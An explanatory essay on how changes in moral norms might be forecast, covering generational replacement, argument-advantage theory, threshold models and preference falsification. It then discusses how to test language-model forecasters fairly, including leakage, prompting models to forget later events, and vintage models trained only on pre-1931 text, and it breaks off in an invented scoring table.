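### Why a reconstruction is not a forecast

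Reconstructing past norms, even perfectly, would be easier than forecasting future ones. Ramezani and colleagues could estimate how people regarded smoking in the 1970s from text written at the time. Someone forecasting attitudes to smoking in the 2040s has no text from that decade, and has to predict what people will write as well as interpret it. Ramezani and colleagues describe their method as inference backward in time, and treat moral forecasting as a possibility for later work.

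Researchers looking back also know which changes mattered. Slavery makes a good example because everyone knows how the argument ended. Someone reading in 1830 would have found confident attacks on slavery and confident defences of it, along with many other causes that later failed or succeeded only for a while. Extending past trends is the obvious way to choose between them, but it can fail. Leach and colleagues found no clear sign that the growth in moral concern had sped up or slowed down over 160 years. However, an American who had watched opinion harden against alcohol before Prohibition began in 1920, and expected that trend to continue, would have been badly wrong by its repeal in 1933.

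## How predictable is norm change by any method?

Extending the trend against alcohol into the 1930s would have produced a badly wrong forecast, but one failure is weak evidence about how well extending trends works across many issues. Forecasters can also estimate how opinion will move as older people die, measure which arguments people find relevant, or repeat the last poll, all without a language model. A language model improves forecasts only if it beats the best of these methods. These methods predict slow changes over four to eight years fairly well, but they are only slightly better than repeating the last poll over a year or two, and they predict sudden shifts badly.

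### How opinion moves when nobody changes their mind

Every year some older adults die and some teenagers reach adulthood. If the two groups disagree, public opinion changes even if nobody changes their mind. Sociologists call this generational replacement.

In a hypothetical town of 1,000 adults, 450 want marijuana to be legal. Each year 20 older residents die, 4 of them supporters, and 20 teenagers turn 18, 14 of them supporters. Support rises by 10 people a year, or one percentage point, and reaches 55% after ten years. Forecasting this requires a survey broken down by age, a table of death rates and a guess about the views of people now too young for the survey. The guess matters because everyone who turns 18 in the next ten years is a child today.

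American attitudes to premarital sex have changed largely because younger generations replaced older ones. *Sexual morality*, by the data scientist Allen Downey, analysed General Social Survey answers from 1972 to 2024 and found that the share calling premarital sex always or almost always wrong fell from about 47% to about 20%. More than 70% of people born in 1900 objected, compared with close to 10% of those born in the 2000s. When Downey held the mix of birth years constant, opinion varied by only about 8 points over the whole period, and opposition rose between 1980 and 2000.

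Opposition to same-sex relations followed a different pattern. It barely moved between 1972 and 1990, then fell by almost 50 points in 30 years. In the imaginary town, 600 of the 1,000 adults would be new after 30 years, so replacement alone could produce a 50-point fall only if the newcomers' opposition were 83 points lower than that of the people they replaced. Many Americans must therefore have changed their minds. In *The Remarkable Decline of Homophobia*, Downey found that people in almost every birth cohort became less hostile to homosexuality as they got older. This change did not happen at any particular age, so ageing itself probably did not cause it.

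*America's Liberal Social Climate and Trends* (Hout, 2022) applied the same distinction to 283 GSS variables, calling the differences between cohorts "climate" and the trends within them "weather". Americans born in the 1980s and 1990s were more liberal than those born before 1930 on 60% of the variables and more conservative on 5%. Within cohorts, the trend was liberal on 48% and conservative on 11%. The differences between cohorts were more consistently liberal, so they are easier to forecast than the trends within cohorts.

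Replacement is too slow to explain short-term swings such as the six-point fall in Gallup's marijuana figure in the two years after 2023. In the imaginary town, 4% of adults would be new after two years, so replacement could not have moved support by more than four points even if every newcomer disagreed with the person they replaced. Replacement should also have raised support, because younger adults are more favourable.

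A forecaster can also be wrong about the views of new generations. Good Authority's *Young Republicans are becoming more conservative* reports that the liberal consensus on gender roles, gay marriage and marijuana is weakening, led partly by younger Republicans. If that continues, forecasts that assume each generation is more liberal than the last will overestimate how far opinion moves, and may get the direction wrong.

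### Which side is easier to argue for?

Generational replacement does not explain why the young disagree with the old on some issues and not others. In Downey's data, disapproval of extramarital sex has barely changed in 50 years, while disapproval of premarital and same-sex relations has fallen a long way. He conjectures that objections based on immediate harm last longer than those based on religion or social convention.

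Pontus Strimling, Irina Vartanova, Fredrik Jansson and Kimmo Eriksson had already developed a more precise theory along these lines. As Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022), in *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, explain, it rests on four assumptions:

1. People come across moral arguments in daily life, from other people or in the media.
2. Both liberals and conservatives accept arguments about harm, violence, fairness and liberty as relevant, but only conservatives accept arguments about things like authority and purity.
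3. People largely agree on which kinds of argument can support which side of an issue, even when they disagree about the issue itself.
4. People are more likely to change their minds when they hear an argument of a kind they consider relevant.

If these assumptions hold, opinion should drift towards the side that is easier to defend with arguments nearly everyone accepts. That side has the argument advantage, and opinion should drift faster when that advantage is larger.

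To measure the advantage, the researchers ask people a yes-or-no question, such as whether they favour the death penalty for murder. Participants see a list of generic arguments, such as "someone acts unfairly", and tick the ones that justify their own answer. They also tick the ones they expect an opponent to use. For each generally accepted argument, the researchers take the share of participants who chose it for "yes" and subtract the share who chose it for "no". The average of these differences is the argument advantage of "yes", which ranges from −1 to 1.

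Suppose the list had only three such arguments, and the question was whether to legalise marijuana. The figures are invented.

| Argument | Chosen for "yes" | Chosen for "no" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People should be free to choose | 70% | 10% | +0.6 |
| Someone is harmed | 20% | 50% | −0.3 |
| Someone is treated unfairly | 30% | 10% | +0.2 |

Legalisation would have an argument advantage of 0.5/3, or about 0.17. Supporters and opponents of an opinion give nearly the same scores, as do men and women, and young and old people. The agreement between supporters and opponents matters for forecasting, because otherwise the score might just measure how popular an opinion already is.

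Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Global directions of change in moral norms*, set out a mathematical model of how the drift would spread. At each step, everyone has a small chance *d* of hearing an argument for another person's opinion. A conservative who hears an argument for the opposite view switches with probability *s*, whichever side it supports. A liberal switches to the advantaged opinion with probability *s* too, but abandons it with a lower probability, (1 − *a*)*s*, where *a* is the size of the advantage. Let *q* be the share of liberals in the population, and let *l* and *c* be the shares of liberals and conservatives who hold the advantaged opinion. The share among conservatives then changes at each step by

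*d* × *s* × *q* × (*l* − *c*).

Conservative support rises by half a percentage point per step (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2) if *d* is 0.1, *s* is 0.5, half the population is liberal, and 70% of liberals and 50% of conservatives hold the opinion. Conservatives follow liberals because they meet more and more people who argue for the opinion. That could be how a conservative today comes to hold views that were liberal a generation ago. But in this model the advantaged opinion eventually keeps gaining, so a long trend can reverse only if the arguments change, and the researchers assume that the arguments stay fixed.

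The theory fits past American opinion well. Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development* reports that the four researchers compared it with more than 40 years of polling on 74 issues. The balance of generally accepted arguments explained more than half of the variation in how fast opinion changed. The researchers say views on gay rights moved quickly because arguments for same-sex marriage appeal to fairness, while those against it appeal to authority and purity. Views on euthanasia and on banning pornography moved slowly, and both issues have strong arguments on each side.

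The Institute for Futures Studies, where Strimling and Vartanova work, then published a prediction for each of the 74 issues. The good fit is only indirect evidence that these predictions will come true, because the researchers already had the outcomes that the theory fit.

### Who is moved by which arguments?

Jansson and Strimling (2025), in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, tested the fourth assumption in an experiment. In 2018 they asked Americans on an online work platform to rate their agreement with nine statements from −100 to 100. The participants answered again about a week later. One group saw no arguments, a second first read an argument for each statement that appealed to harm or fairness, and a third first read one that appealed to loyalty, authority or purity. On same-sex marriage, for instance, the second group read that a ban discriminates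 against gay people, and the third read that stable relationships are the foundation of a stable society.

The analysis covered 375 people who completed both surveys and passed the attention checks. Their agreement changed by these amounts on average:

| | No argument | Harm or fairness | Loyalty, authority or purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | −3.5 | +5.7 | +4.5 |
| Liberals | −3.3 | +5.6 | −5.5 |

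Arguments about harm and fairness moved both liberals and conservatives, while arguments about loyalty, authority and purity moved only conservatives. The difference between the liberals' −5.5 and −3.3 could easily be due to chance. The theory depends on this pattern, and the finding matters because earlier experiments had given mixed results.

The effects are small, about nine points on a 200-point scale compared with the group that saw no arguments. Participants also answered right after reading, so the experiment can't show whether the change lasted. A trend over decades would require the change to last or people to hear such arguments repeatedly.

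The process also "can't work unless people are actually discussing it", Strimling told Nautilus, a science magazine. The theory's forecasts should therefore be less accurate where a government suppresses debate.

### Did the forecasts come true?

In their 2022 paper, Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson turned the theory into numerical forecasts. They worked in logits, where the logit of a share *y* is the natural logarithm of *y*/(1 − *y*). This keeps every forecast between 0% and 100%, and slows the change as an opinion approaches either end. The forecast is

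logit(future share) = logit(present share) + (α + β × argument advantage) × number of steps.

The researchers estimated α and β from past trends across many issues. With data up to 2018, α was 0.00 and β was 0.24, so an opinion with an argument advantage of 0.5 gains 0.12 logits per step. Five steps would take such an opinion from 60% to 73%, but one that started at 90% would reach only 94%.

They compared this method with two simpler ones, a naive baseline that predicts no change and a method that extends each issue's own past trend. For a backtest, they used only data available in an earlier year to forecast the 2018 GSS results for 63 opinions. They then made a preregistered forecast for a survey whose results NORC had not yet released. The pandemic delayed that survey from 2020 to 2021, and it included 60 of the opinions they had forecast.

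In this table, the typical miss is the root mean square error in percentage points, which gives large misses more weight than the mean absolute error does.

| Forecast | No change | Past trend | Argument advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2010 to 2018 | 6.7 | 5.3 | 4.5 |
| From 2012 to 2018 | 6.7 | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| From 2014 to 2018 | 4.8 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| From 2016 to 2018 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| From 2018 to 2021 | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

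In the backtest, argument advantage clearly beat the naive baseline over eight years, and beat past trends by a smaller margin. Over two years it did no better than past trends. The backtest probably overstates the method's accuracy, because the researchers collected the argument ratings well after 2010. By then, support for gay rights had already grown, and the public debate may have taught people which arguments belonged to which side.

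The forecast for 2021 avoids the problem, and its results are weaker. Argument advantage still beat the naive baseline by a statistically significant margin, but only just, and it tied with past trends. It predicted the direction of change correctly for 68% of the opinions, compared with 60% for past trends and about 50% for guessing. Many of the 60 opinions covered closely related subjects, such as abortion in different circumstances, so they were not 60 independent tests.

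On marijuana, forecasts based on past trends were off by 4.4 points, those based on argument advantage by 5.5, and the naive baseline, which predicted no change, by 7.4. Support had kept rising, so any method that predicted a rise beat the baseline. If support had fallen, as it did after 2023, the baseline would have been more accurate than those methods.

Two things made 2021 unusually hard to predict. The GSS had switched from in-person interviews to a mainly online survey, and its response rate had dropped from 60% to 17%. Nationwide protests had also followed the murder of George Floyd, and supporters of Donald Trump had attacked the US Capitol. When the researchers left out 14 questions connected with those events, argument advantage got the direction of change right for 76% of the rest, and its typical miss fell to 4.0 points, compared with 4.3 for past trends. This analysis was not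 preregistered, and a forecaster in 2018 could not have known which 14 questions to leave out.

Strimling and his co-authors expect such events to matter less over longer periods, as the steady effect of arguments accumulates. Their forecasts for 102 opinions run to 2030, so later GSS rounds can test this. Accepting homosexuality has one of the largest argument advantages they have measured, but in an early sign against the theory, Downey found that opposition to same-sex relations has risen a little since 2020, a period that includes the reversal in the 2024 GSS. The rise may be temporary, but if the researchers attributed every miss to a temporary event, no result could count against the theory.

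### The same theory in 94 societies

In a 2025 study, Strimling and colleagues tested whether a theory fitted to American opinion also applies elsewhere. They measured the argument advantage on 33 moral issues and compared it with changes in opinion across 94 societies since the 1980s. The two correlated at .63. The relationship was stronger in societies where people relied more on harm and fairness in their moral judgements, as the theory predicts.

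The prediction failed most clearly on whether legal immigrants should have the same rights as citizens. Equal rights had an argument advantage of 0.47, one of the largest in the study, but support fell. The researchers suggest that as migration grew, people worried more about its economic and social consequences, which a list of moral arguments doesn't capture. The prediction was also wrong about keeping found money, which became more acceptable although neither side had an argument advantage. Parents beating their children became slightly more acceptable in the 35 countries with data, despite a clear argument disadvantage.

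These results still show more order than one might expect from such varied societies. According to the researchers, Ronald Inglehart's theory that prosperity changes values does not predict how fast opinion will change on each issue, and they know of no other rival theory that does. However, they collected argument ratings only from Greece and the United States, and only after most of the change had happened. Nearly all the evidence for their theory comes from the same small group. Another of their studies, *Cognitive ability and ideology join forces in the culture war*, reports a correlation of .79 between argument advantage and opinion trends on 35 policies. Independent teams have so far run few tests of this kind on the theory.

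### Social scientists against simple rules

Grossmann, Rotella and colleagues (2023), in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists’ forecasts of societal change*, ran two forecasting tournaments to test whether experts know things that a trend line leaves out. Teams of social scientists received past data and forecast each month of the following year. The forecasts covered ideological preferences, political polarization, life satisfaction, the mood of social media posts, and bias concerning race or women's careers.

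The first tournament drew 359 forecasts from 86 teams. Six months later the researchers held a second one, which let teams revise their forecasts using newer data and drew 546 forecasts from 120 teams. On average, the social scientists were no more accurate than simple statistical models, including the historical average, a straight line through past data, and a random walk, which amounts to the naive baseline. They were also no more accurate than the combined forecasts of 802 members of the public.

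Teams tended to be more accurate when they had expertise in the subject, combined several disciplines, used simpler models or based their forecasts on earlier data. These are associations, so recruiting someone from another discipline would not necessarily make a team more accurate. But the link between accuracy and simpler models or earlier data fits the GSS results, where extending a trend worked about as well as any other method over short periods.

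Forecasting change over one year is hard because the real change is usually small compared with the noise in the measurements. The experts might have done better over ten years. Also, several of the topics, such as life satisfaction, are not norms.

The standard for a language model therefore depends on how far ahead it forecasts. Over a year or two, consistently beating the naive baseline would be a good result. Over four to eight years, the model should also beat forecasts based on past trends and argument advantage, which means typically missing by less than about four or five points on GSS questions. It might do this partly by estimating argument advantage from text, even for issues that no survey has covered, if it can recognise kinds of argument. Jansson and Strimling asked GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, to classify the 18 short arguments in their experiment by the moral concern they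 appealed to. It labelled all of them as intended, though this doesn't show that it can forecast opinion.

### How one person can decide whether a hundred join

All these methods assume that small causes have small effects. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter gave an example in which they don't. He imagined 100 people in a square who might join a riot. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. One person has a threshold of 0, another has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99.

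The person with threshold 0 starts rioting alone. The person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins. That makes two, enough for the person with threshold 2 to join, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

If one person's threshold changes from 1 to 2, the first person still starts rioting, but nobody is willing to join a single rioter, so the riot ends with one participant. The average threshold rises only from 49.50 to 49.51. No poll could detect that difference, and a forecaster who knew the average exactly still could not tell whether to expect one rioter or a hundred.

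The same reasoning applies to norms that people enforce on each other. Someone may admit to smoking marijuana only after five acquaintances have admitted it, or stop laughing at a racist joke only when most of the room has stopped. Whether the old norm survives then depends on exactly how people's thresholds are distributed, especially among the people who would change first.

Granovetter built the example to be fragile, since each person who joins is only just enough to bring in the next. If the person with threshold 99 had a threshold of 0 instead, two people would start the riot, and everyone would still join even if someone else's threshold changed from 1 to 2. So some populations are predictable, but in others a small change to one person's threshold can change the outcome. A forecaster who can't see the thresholds can't easily tell which kind of population they are looking at.

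Survey data contain fewer sudden jumps than this example might suggest. Even the fall in opposition to same-sex relations, which Downey calls astonishingly fast, took about 30 years. Perhaps most people don't wait for others before telling an interviewer what they think. Thresholds probably matter more for what people do and say in front of each other, which the GSS mostly doesn't measure.

### Opinions that people hide

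Thresholds would be easier to estimate if people were open about what they wanted. The economist Timur Kuran argued that they often aren't, because people who voice unpopular opinions can lose friends, a job or their freedom. He called the result preference falsification, which means that social pressure leads people to publicly state views that differ from their private ones.

Suppose 90% of a village has publicly supported a ban on alcohol for ten years. Over that time, private support has fallen from 80% to 40%, but secret opponents stay quiet because they see a large majority in favour. Then a respected doctor speaks against the ban. A few people agree aloud, which makes it safer for others to agree, and within a month most villagers no longer publicly support the ban. A forecaster who had followed only public statements would have seen ten years of stability followed by a collapse.

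Kuran used this argument to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including many of the dissidents who took part. He also explained why such events look inevitable afterwards. Once a regime has fallen, people who supported it in public have good reason to say they always opposed it, and historians find plenty of evidence of discontent that was much harder to find beforehand.

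The argument is hard to test, because people who hide their views also hide the evidence that they are doing so. A sudden shift alone doesn't prove that people had been hiding their views, because they may have sincerely changed their minds after a shocking event, as some Americans probably did about the police in 2020. Researchers can compare answers given to an interviewer with answers given privately, but a frightened respondent may distrust a promise of anonymity too. Even an accurate measure of private opinion would not show how much encouragement each person needed before speaking up.

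### When change provokes opposition

A successful change in norms can also turn people against it. Such backlash differs from preference falsification because people really change their minds, or start to care more about a view they already held.

According to a January newsletter from the Survey Center on American Life (2026), a research organisation, about one in three Millennials raised in religious households left their childhood church over the treatment of gay and lesbian people. In 2014, seven in ten Millennials said that anti-gay messages from religious groups were alienating young people. They were reacting against an old norm and the institutions that defended it.

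In 2014, seven in ten Millennials also said that anti-gay messages from religious groups were alienating young people. They were reacting against an old norm and the institutions that defended it.

Generation Z grew up when many leading cultural institutions had become far less tolerant of criticism of LGBTQ policies. Some of them may have reacted against those institutions much as Millennials had reacted against churches. This explanation would fit Good Authority's account of younger Republicans, but the evidence for it is mostly timing. Party leaders, new media or a change in who answers surveys could produce the same pattern.

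Preference falsification could also produce a fall in young people's stated support for gay marriage. If some always had doubts but thought it unwise to mention them, the fall might mean only that they now feel freer to speak. The difference matters for a forecast because a fall caused by hidden doubts stops once everyone has admitted to theirs, while in a backlash more people can keep turning against gay marriage.

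Knowing that backlashes happen is also of little use to a forecaster without some rule for when they will happen. Opposition to same-sex relations fell for about 30 years before it rose slightly, so someone who predicted a backlash every year would have been wrong for most of that time.

### What a model can learn from public writing

A language model learns mainly from text that people were willing to publish, so it is especially likely to miss opinions they hide. In the village with the alcohol ban, the local newspaper would have printed much the same praise of the ban for ten years. A model trained on every issue could describe the public norm accurately and still have no evidence that it was about to collapse. Because the praise was so consistent, the model might give the norm a higher chance of lasting than a cautious human forecaster would.

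One reply is that people also post anonymously on forums, confess things to strangers and keep diaries, and some of this writing reaches the training data. A villager who praises the ban in the newspaper may anonymously ask an online forum how to brew beer at home. A model could in principle detect a growing gap between anonymous and signed writing on the same subject, and treat it as a sign that the norm is weaker than it looks.

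This is plausible, but anonymous writing has its own faults. Forum posters are not a representative sample, and some exaggerate or say shocking things for fun. A few prolific writers can make a rare opinion look common. Diaries and private letters are more candid, but most never become public, and those that do often appear decades later, which makes them more useful to historians than to forecasters. People who fear punishment may not write down their views at all.

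Anonymous text would therefore be most useful alongside surveys that protect respondents' privacy, as a hint about where to look for hidden disagreement. It is less likely to show when that disagreement will surface, because even a candid diary will rarely record how many neighbours would have to speak up before its writer did.

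## How can a forecast of norm change be tested fairly?

Researchers can test whether a language model forecasts norms better than a trend line does. They pick a date, hide everything after it, ask for a forecast and compare it with later survey results. This works badly if the language model was trained on text that describes the outcome, a problem that is easy to rule out for a trend line because anyone can see which numbers went into it.

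Suppose a researcher gives a current model the GSS figures on marijuana up to 2010 and asks for the 2018 figure. The correct answer, 61%, has long been public. If the model gives that answer, the researcher can't tell whether it forecast the figure or recalled it from its training data. This problem is called leakage, which means that information from after the supposed cutoff has reached the model being tested.

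### Why leakage is hard to rule out

The safest test uses questions whose answers don't exist yet. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) calls this the gold standard. Strimling and his co-authors came close to it when they registered forecasts for a GSS round before NORC released the results. But a forecast eight years ahead takes eight years to score, and by then few people will still use the model that made it. Researchers therefore mostly run backtests, in which a model forecasts a past period as if it hadn't happened yet.

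A model can benefit from leakage in a backtest without having seen the survey result. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, explain that the causes of an outcome also leave traces in other text from the same years. A model asked to forecast later attitudes to same-sex marriage as if it were 2010 may not have seen the 2018 GSS tables, but it has been trained on text about the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling and many same-sex weddings.

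Even a small leak of information about the outcome can greatly improve a forecast's score. Suppose a model with no leaked information would have forecast 70% support for legalising marijuana in 2025, when Gallup found 64%. Its error would have been 6 points, or 36 when squared. If leaked information pulls the forecast halfway to the truth, to 67%, the error is 3 points, or 9 when squared, so halving the error removes three quarters of the squared error. Zhang and Stadie derive the same result for yes-or-no events, assuming that leaks pull forecasts straight towards the outcome. They also conclude that leakage distorts scores most where the outcome surprised people and the training text covered it well. The best-known changes in American norms were both surprising and well covered.

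A common check compares a model's accuracy on questions from before and after its training cutoff, and treats a drop as a sign of leakage. Zhang and Stadie showed that this check is unreliable. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after their cutoffs, so none could have read the answers. When they split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half, four of the five did significantly better on the earlier half, a drop that the check would wrongly treat as leakage. This was probably because the models legitimately knew more about the period just before the earlier questions.

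Zhang and Stadie recommend checking for a sudden jump in error at the training cutoff, or comparing the model with a similar one whose training data ended earlier. On leading models, these methods revealed only one sign of leakage at a cutoff, so backtests are not always badly contaminated. The GSS usually runs only every two years, which leaves too few dates to locate a jump, so a comparison model would probably be more practical for norms.

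Stated cutoffs can also be wrong. OpenAI gives October 2023 as the cutoff for GPT-4o. When Paleka and colleagues told the model its knowledge ran to November, it correctly dated a meeting between presidents Biden and Xi to 15 November. This may have been a guess, since newspapers were already discussing a visit in October. The researchers suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, or counting from the model's release date. For a survey, that gap should end before the interviews begin, because other polls may report the same shift in opinion well before the GSS results appear.

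Letting the model search the web can also cause leakage. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020 and got results about American politics, although the date became strongly linked with politics only after the 2021 attack on the Capitol.

The choice of question can also reveal information about the future. In 2021 someone might have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A forecaster who knows that the answer is being scored in 2025 can deduce that she didn't, because she would have turned 100 in 2026 and the question could be settled earlier only if she had died. Similarly, a researcher who asks a model to imagine that it is 1985 and forecast support for same-sex marriage reveals that the subject will later matter enough to be surveyed.

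### Asking a modern model to forget

The easiest way to hide later events from a model is to tell it that they haven't happened. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) reproduces a typical instruction, which tells the model that its memory ends on 31 December of a given year and that it must assume it never learned anything later.

*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested such instructions on three models, including GPT-4o. They worked for about 82.5% of direct questions about facts, such as who is president, and about 70% of questions about words whose meaning had changed. For example, a model with a supposed cutoff of 2010 should define "TikTok" as the sound of a clock. But the instructions worked for only about 19.2% of questions about the consequences of a later event. For example, a model with a supposed cutoff of 2018 should say that the Tokyo Olympics will be held in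 2020, because the pandemic that delayed them to 2021 came after that cutoff.

Forecasting norms is most like the Olympics question. Nobody asks the model about the court rulings, protests or films that changed people's minds, so the instruction gives it no obvious fact to suppress, but those events can still affect its answer. According to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), the instruction fails because models can't reliably judge which parts of their knowledge came later.

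Models that reason before answering did better on consequences. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on about 70% of them and OpenAI's o3 on about half. But a reasoning model may remember that the pandemic delayed the Olympics and work out that someone in 2018 would have expected them in 2020. A forecast made this way measures how well the model imitates ignorance. Similarly, a model that remembers the 64% figure for marijuana could name a plausible wrong number, and a researcher would learn nothing about its ability to forecast.

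Modern models also bring their own period's style and attitudes into writing meant to come from the past. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) asked GPT-4o to continue passages from books published between 1905 and 1914, then used another program to estimate when each continuation was written. They compared these estimates with those for real passages, on a measure where 0 means the two sets have the same distribution. GPT-4o scored 0.31 when given one period passage and 0.35 when given twenty. GPT-1914, a much smaller model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914, scored 0.006.

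Further training on a couple of thousand period passages brought a version of GPT-4o mini down to 0.002, but in a separate test experts could often still pick out the real text. They saw four answers to the same question and tried to identify the one from a real period source. They chose the real answer 56% of the time, the one from a specially trained GPT-4o mini 30% of the time, and the one from GPT-4o 10% of the time. Up to a fifth of the models' answers also contained giveaways, such as a remark that something was "not yet known" in 1914.

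Newer models imitate the past much better. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 866 questions about English-language writing from 1831 to 1930. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was asked for a passage from a given year, a program that dates text usually placed the result within four years of the target. But on writing that had to fit a particular social setting, the best model scored 71.7, on a scale where authentic answers average about 90. The models tended to caricature the period, with too many "thees" and "thous" and exaggeratedly pious women. A model that overstates how strict people used to be will probably misjudge how fast norms changed, because it has the wrong starting point.

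In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth compare a modern model to a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement who cannot forget that the Second World War followed. They argue that no prompt can fully remove this hindsight. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) agree that prompting is unreliable, especially when the later knowledge is only causally related to the question. Both groups prefer models trained without any text about later events.

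### Models trained only on old text

The largest vintage model described so far is talkie, which was trained on English books, newspapers, patents and court cases from before 1931 (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, *Introducing talkie*, 2026). Göttlich and colleagues built Ranke-4B, a family of models with different cutoff dates. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, whose training text ends just before the First World War. Outside English, *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) describes a model of Classical Chinese, and *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) describes a set of Polish models.

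| Model | Language | Text ends | Parameters | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | English | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens |
| Ranke-4B | English | 1913 to 1946 | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens |
| TypewriterLM | English | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens |
| Lüshi-1840 | Classical Chinese | 1840 | 983 million | 1.28 billion characters |
| Wieszcz-XIX | Polish | 1918 | 47 to 349 million | 3.1 billion words |

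All of these are small compared with current commercial models, which train on trillions of tokens. Old text is scarce partly because everything from 1930 was on paper, and the software that transcribes scanned pages makes many mistakes. Levine and colleagues found that, for a given amount of computing, training on ordinary machine transcriptions achieved only 30% of the performance of training on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer transcription software makes fewer mistakes, but it sometimes inserts modern facts, which defeats the purpose of using old text.

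Levine and colleagues checked whether talkie's cutoff was real by measuring the surprise of text about later events. If a model gives a piece of text the probability *p*, the text's surprise is −log₂ *p* bits, so a probability of 1/8 gives 3 bits. Dividing by the text's length in bytes makes long and short passages comparable. The researchers averaged this measure by decade for nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from a *New York Times* feature. The average rose for events after 1930, most sharply for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

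This suggests that talkie has much less information about the world after 1930, but measuring surprise is only loosely related to forecasting. A description of a moon landing may produce high surprise because of its vocabulary, even if talkie would rate space travel as quite likely. The result also doesn't show in which direction talkie would predict change. Luo and colleagues ran a similar test with 2,344 events and added a modern model, Llama 3.1. Its measured surprise stayed roughly flat over time, so the rise in the vintage models' surprise was probably not due to later descriptions being harder to predict in general.

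### How later facts get into old text

The surprise test can miss leaks. An earlier, smaller version of talkie could describe Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and his New Deal laws, which began in 1933. The 13-billion-parameter version can also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such facts can enter the training data through files with the wrong date, or through old books with modern introductions and footnotes.

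Luo and colleagues traced one kind of leak to library records, which sometimes date a journal by the year of its first issue. A journal founded before 1913 could therefore bring in volumes from decades later. TypewriterLM learned about the Civil Rights Act of 1964 this way. For a test of norms, that leak is far more serious than leaking the date of a battle, because one article about the Act could reveal which side of a long moral argument had won.

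The group also asked the models to explain and date historical events. Under 1% of the answers about events after the cutoff showed leaked knowledge. This low rate partly reflects poor recall, since TypewriterLM correctly explained and dated at most 6% of events from before its cutoff, and talkie about 35%.

Liu's first attempt at a Chinese model shows how dating can go wrong. His software assigned each book to the first dynasty named in its opening lines, and it mistook the surname of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, for the sixth-century Liang dynasty. The resulting collection mostly stopped at 1644 but contained twentieth-century material. After Liu re-dated the books, events after 1840 were about 1.38 times as surprising to the new model as events up to 1820, relative to a modern model. His audit still found at least four books probably written after 1840, which none of his tests on the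 model had revealed.

Kocur took a similar approach with Polish. His largest model's loss was about 3.1 bits per byte higher on words that came into use after 1918 than on period words, a gap that modern Polish models did not show. Even so, he estimates that between 0.04% and 0.38% of the training text is later material from one literary library, much of it in translations.

Leaked facts are easy to ask about, but Luo and colleagues warn that social values from after 1913 could leak unnoticed, because finding them would require drawing out particular answers and judging each one. Conversation training is one possible source. Levine and colleagues used etiquette manuals, cookbooks and letter-writing guides from the period to teach talkie to answer questions, but used a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to judge its answers. They acknowledge that this makes its behaviour less true to the period.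 Luo's group limited the risk by allowing answers to contain only words from a pre-1913 source passage, plus common words such as "the". A researcher who wants talkie's forecast of attitudes to divorce would be safer using the version without conversation training.

### A test that nobody seems to have run

No published study appears to have asked a vintage model to forecast later norms and scored the answers. Luo and colleagues mention forecasting from the past only as future work. Yakura and colleagues used the vintage model talkie in an experiment on morality, but they studied living people. Their 240 participants guessed how either talkie or a modern model would judge morally contested situations. Those who guessed talkie's judgments became less inclined to believe that people used to be more moral.

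A proper test would face a gap in the data, because the GSS began in 1972, more than 40 years after talkie's cutoff. A naive baseline would therefore have no GSS figure from 1930 to repeat. Ranke-4B's latest cutoff, 1946, would shorten the gap to about 26 years.

Old text is also a skewed sample of old opinion. Nearly 98% of TypewriterLM's training text comes from books in Harvard's libraries. Yakura and colleagues stress that talking to a vintage model doesn't establish what people of the time believed. A wrong forecast from talkie could therefore come from an error about how norms changed, or from books that didn't reflect the norms of their time.

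Underwood and colleagues suggest a related experiment on manners, in which a researcher would take statements of advice from a 1910 conduct book and measure the probability a model assigns to each one in different years, countries and kinds of writing. Talkie was better than the modern models they tested at assigning probabilities to authentic passages, but much worse than commercial models at writing passages of its own. They think no model is yet accurate enough for the experiment.

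Models with recent cutoffs would fit the survey data better. In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) trained a separate pair of models for each year from 1999 to 2024, using only text available by then. A researcher could give the 2004 model the GSS results up to 2004 and ask it to predict the 2012 results. So far, the group has used its models to predict stock returns from news, and they did about as well as a much larger ordinary model. This suggests that hindsight gave the ordinary model little advantage, though the researchers caution that this advantage can vary by task. Hindsight could matter much more for norms, because a famous change in opinion is discussed in far more text than one day's share price.

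### Scoring the forecasts

Even a forecast without leakage needs a sensible score. In the invented example below, a forecaster predicts the result of each of four survey questions and gives a range that should contain the result nine times out of ten. Figures are percentages of respondents, except in the last two columns, which are in percentage points.

| Question | Last survey | Forecast | 90% range | Result | Baseline's miss | Forecaster's miss |
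|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legalise marijuana | 60 | 66 | 61–71 | 68 | 8 | 2 |
| Premarital sex not wrong | 58 | 61 | 57–65 | 60 | 2 | 1 |
| Favour the death penalty | 64 | 60 | 56–64 | 65 | 1 | 5 |
| Require gun permits | 72 | 73 | 70–76 | 69 | 3 | 4 |

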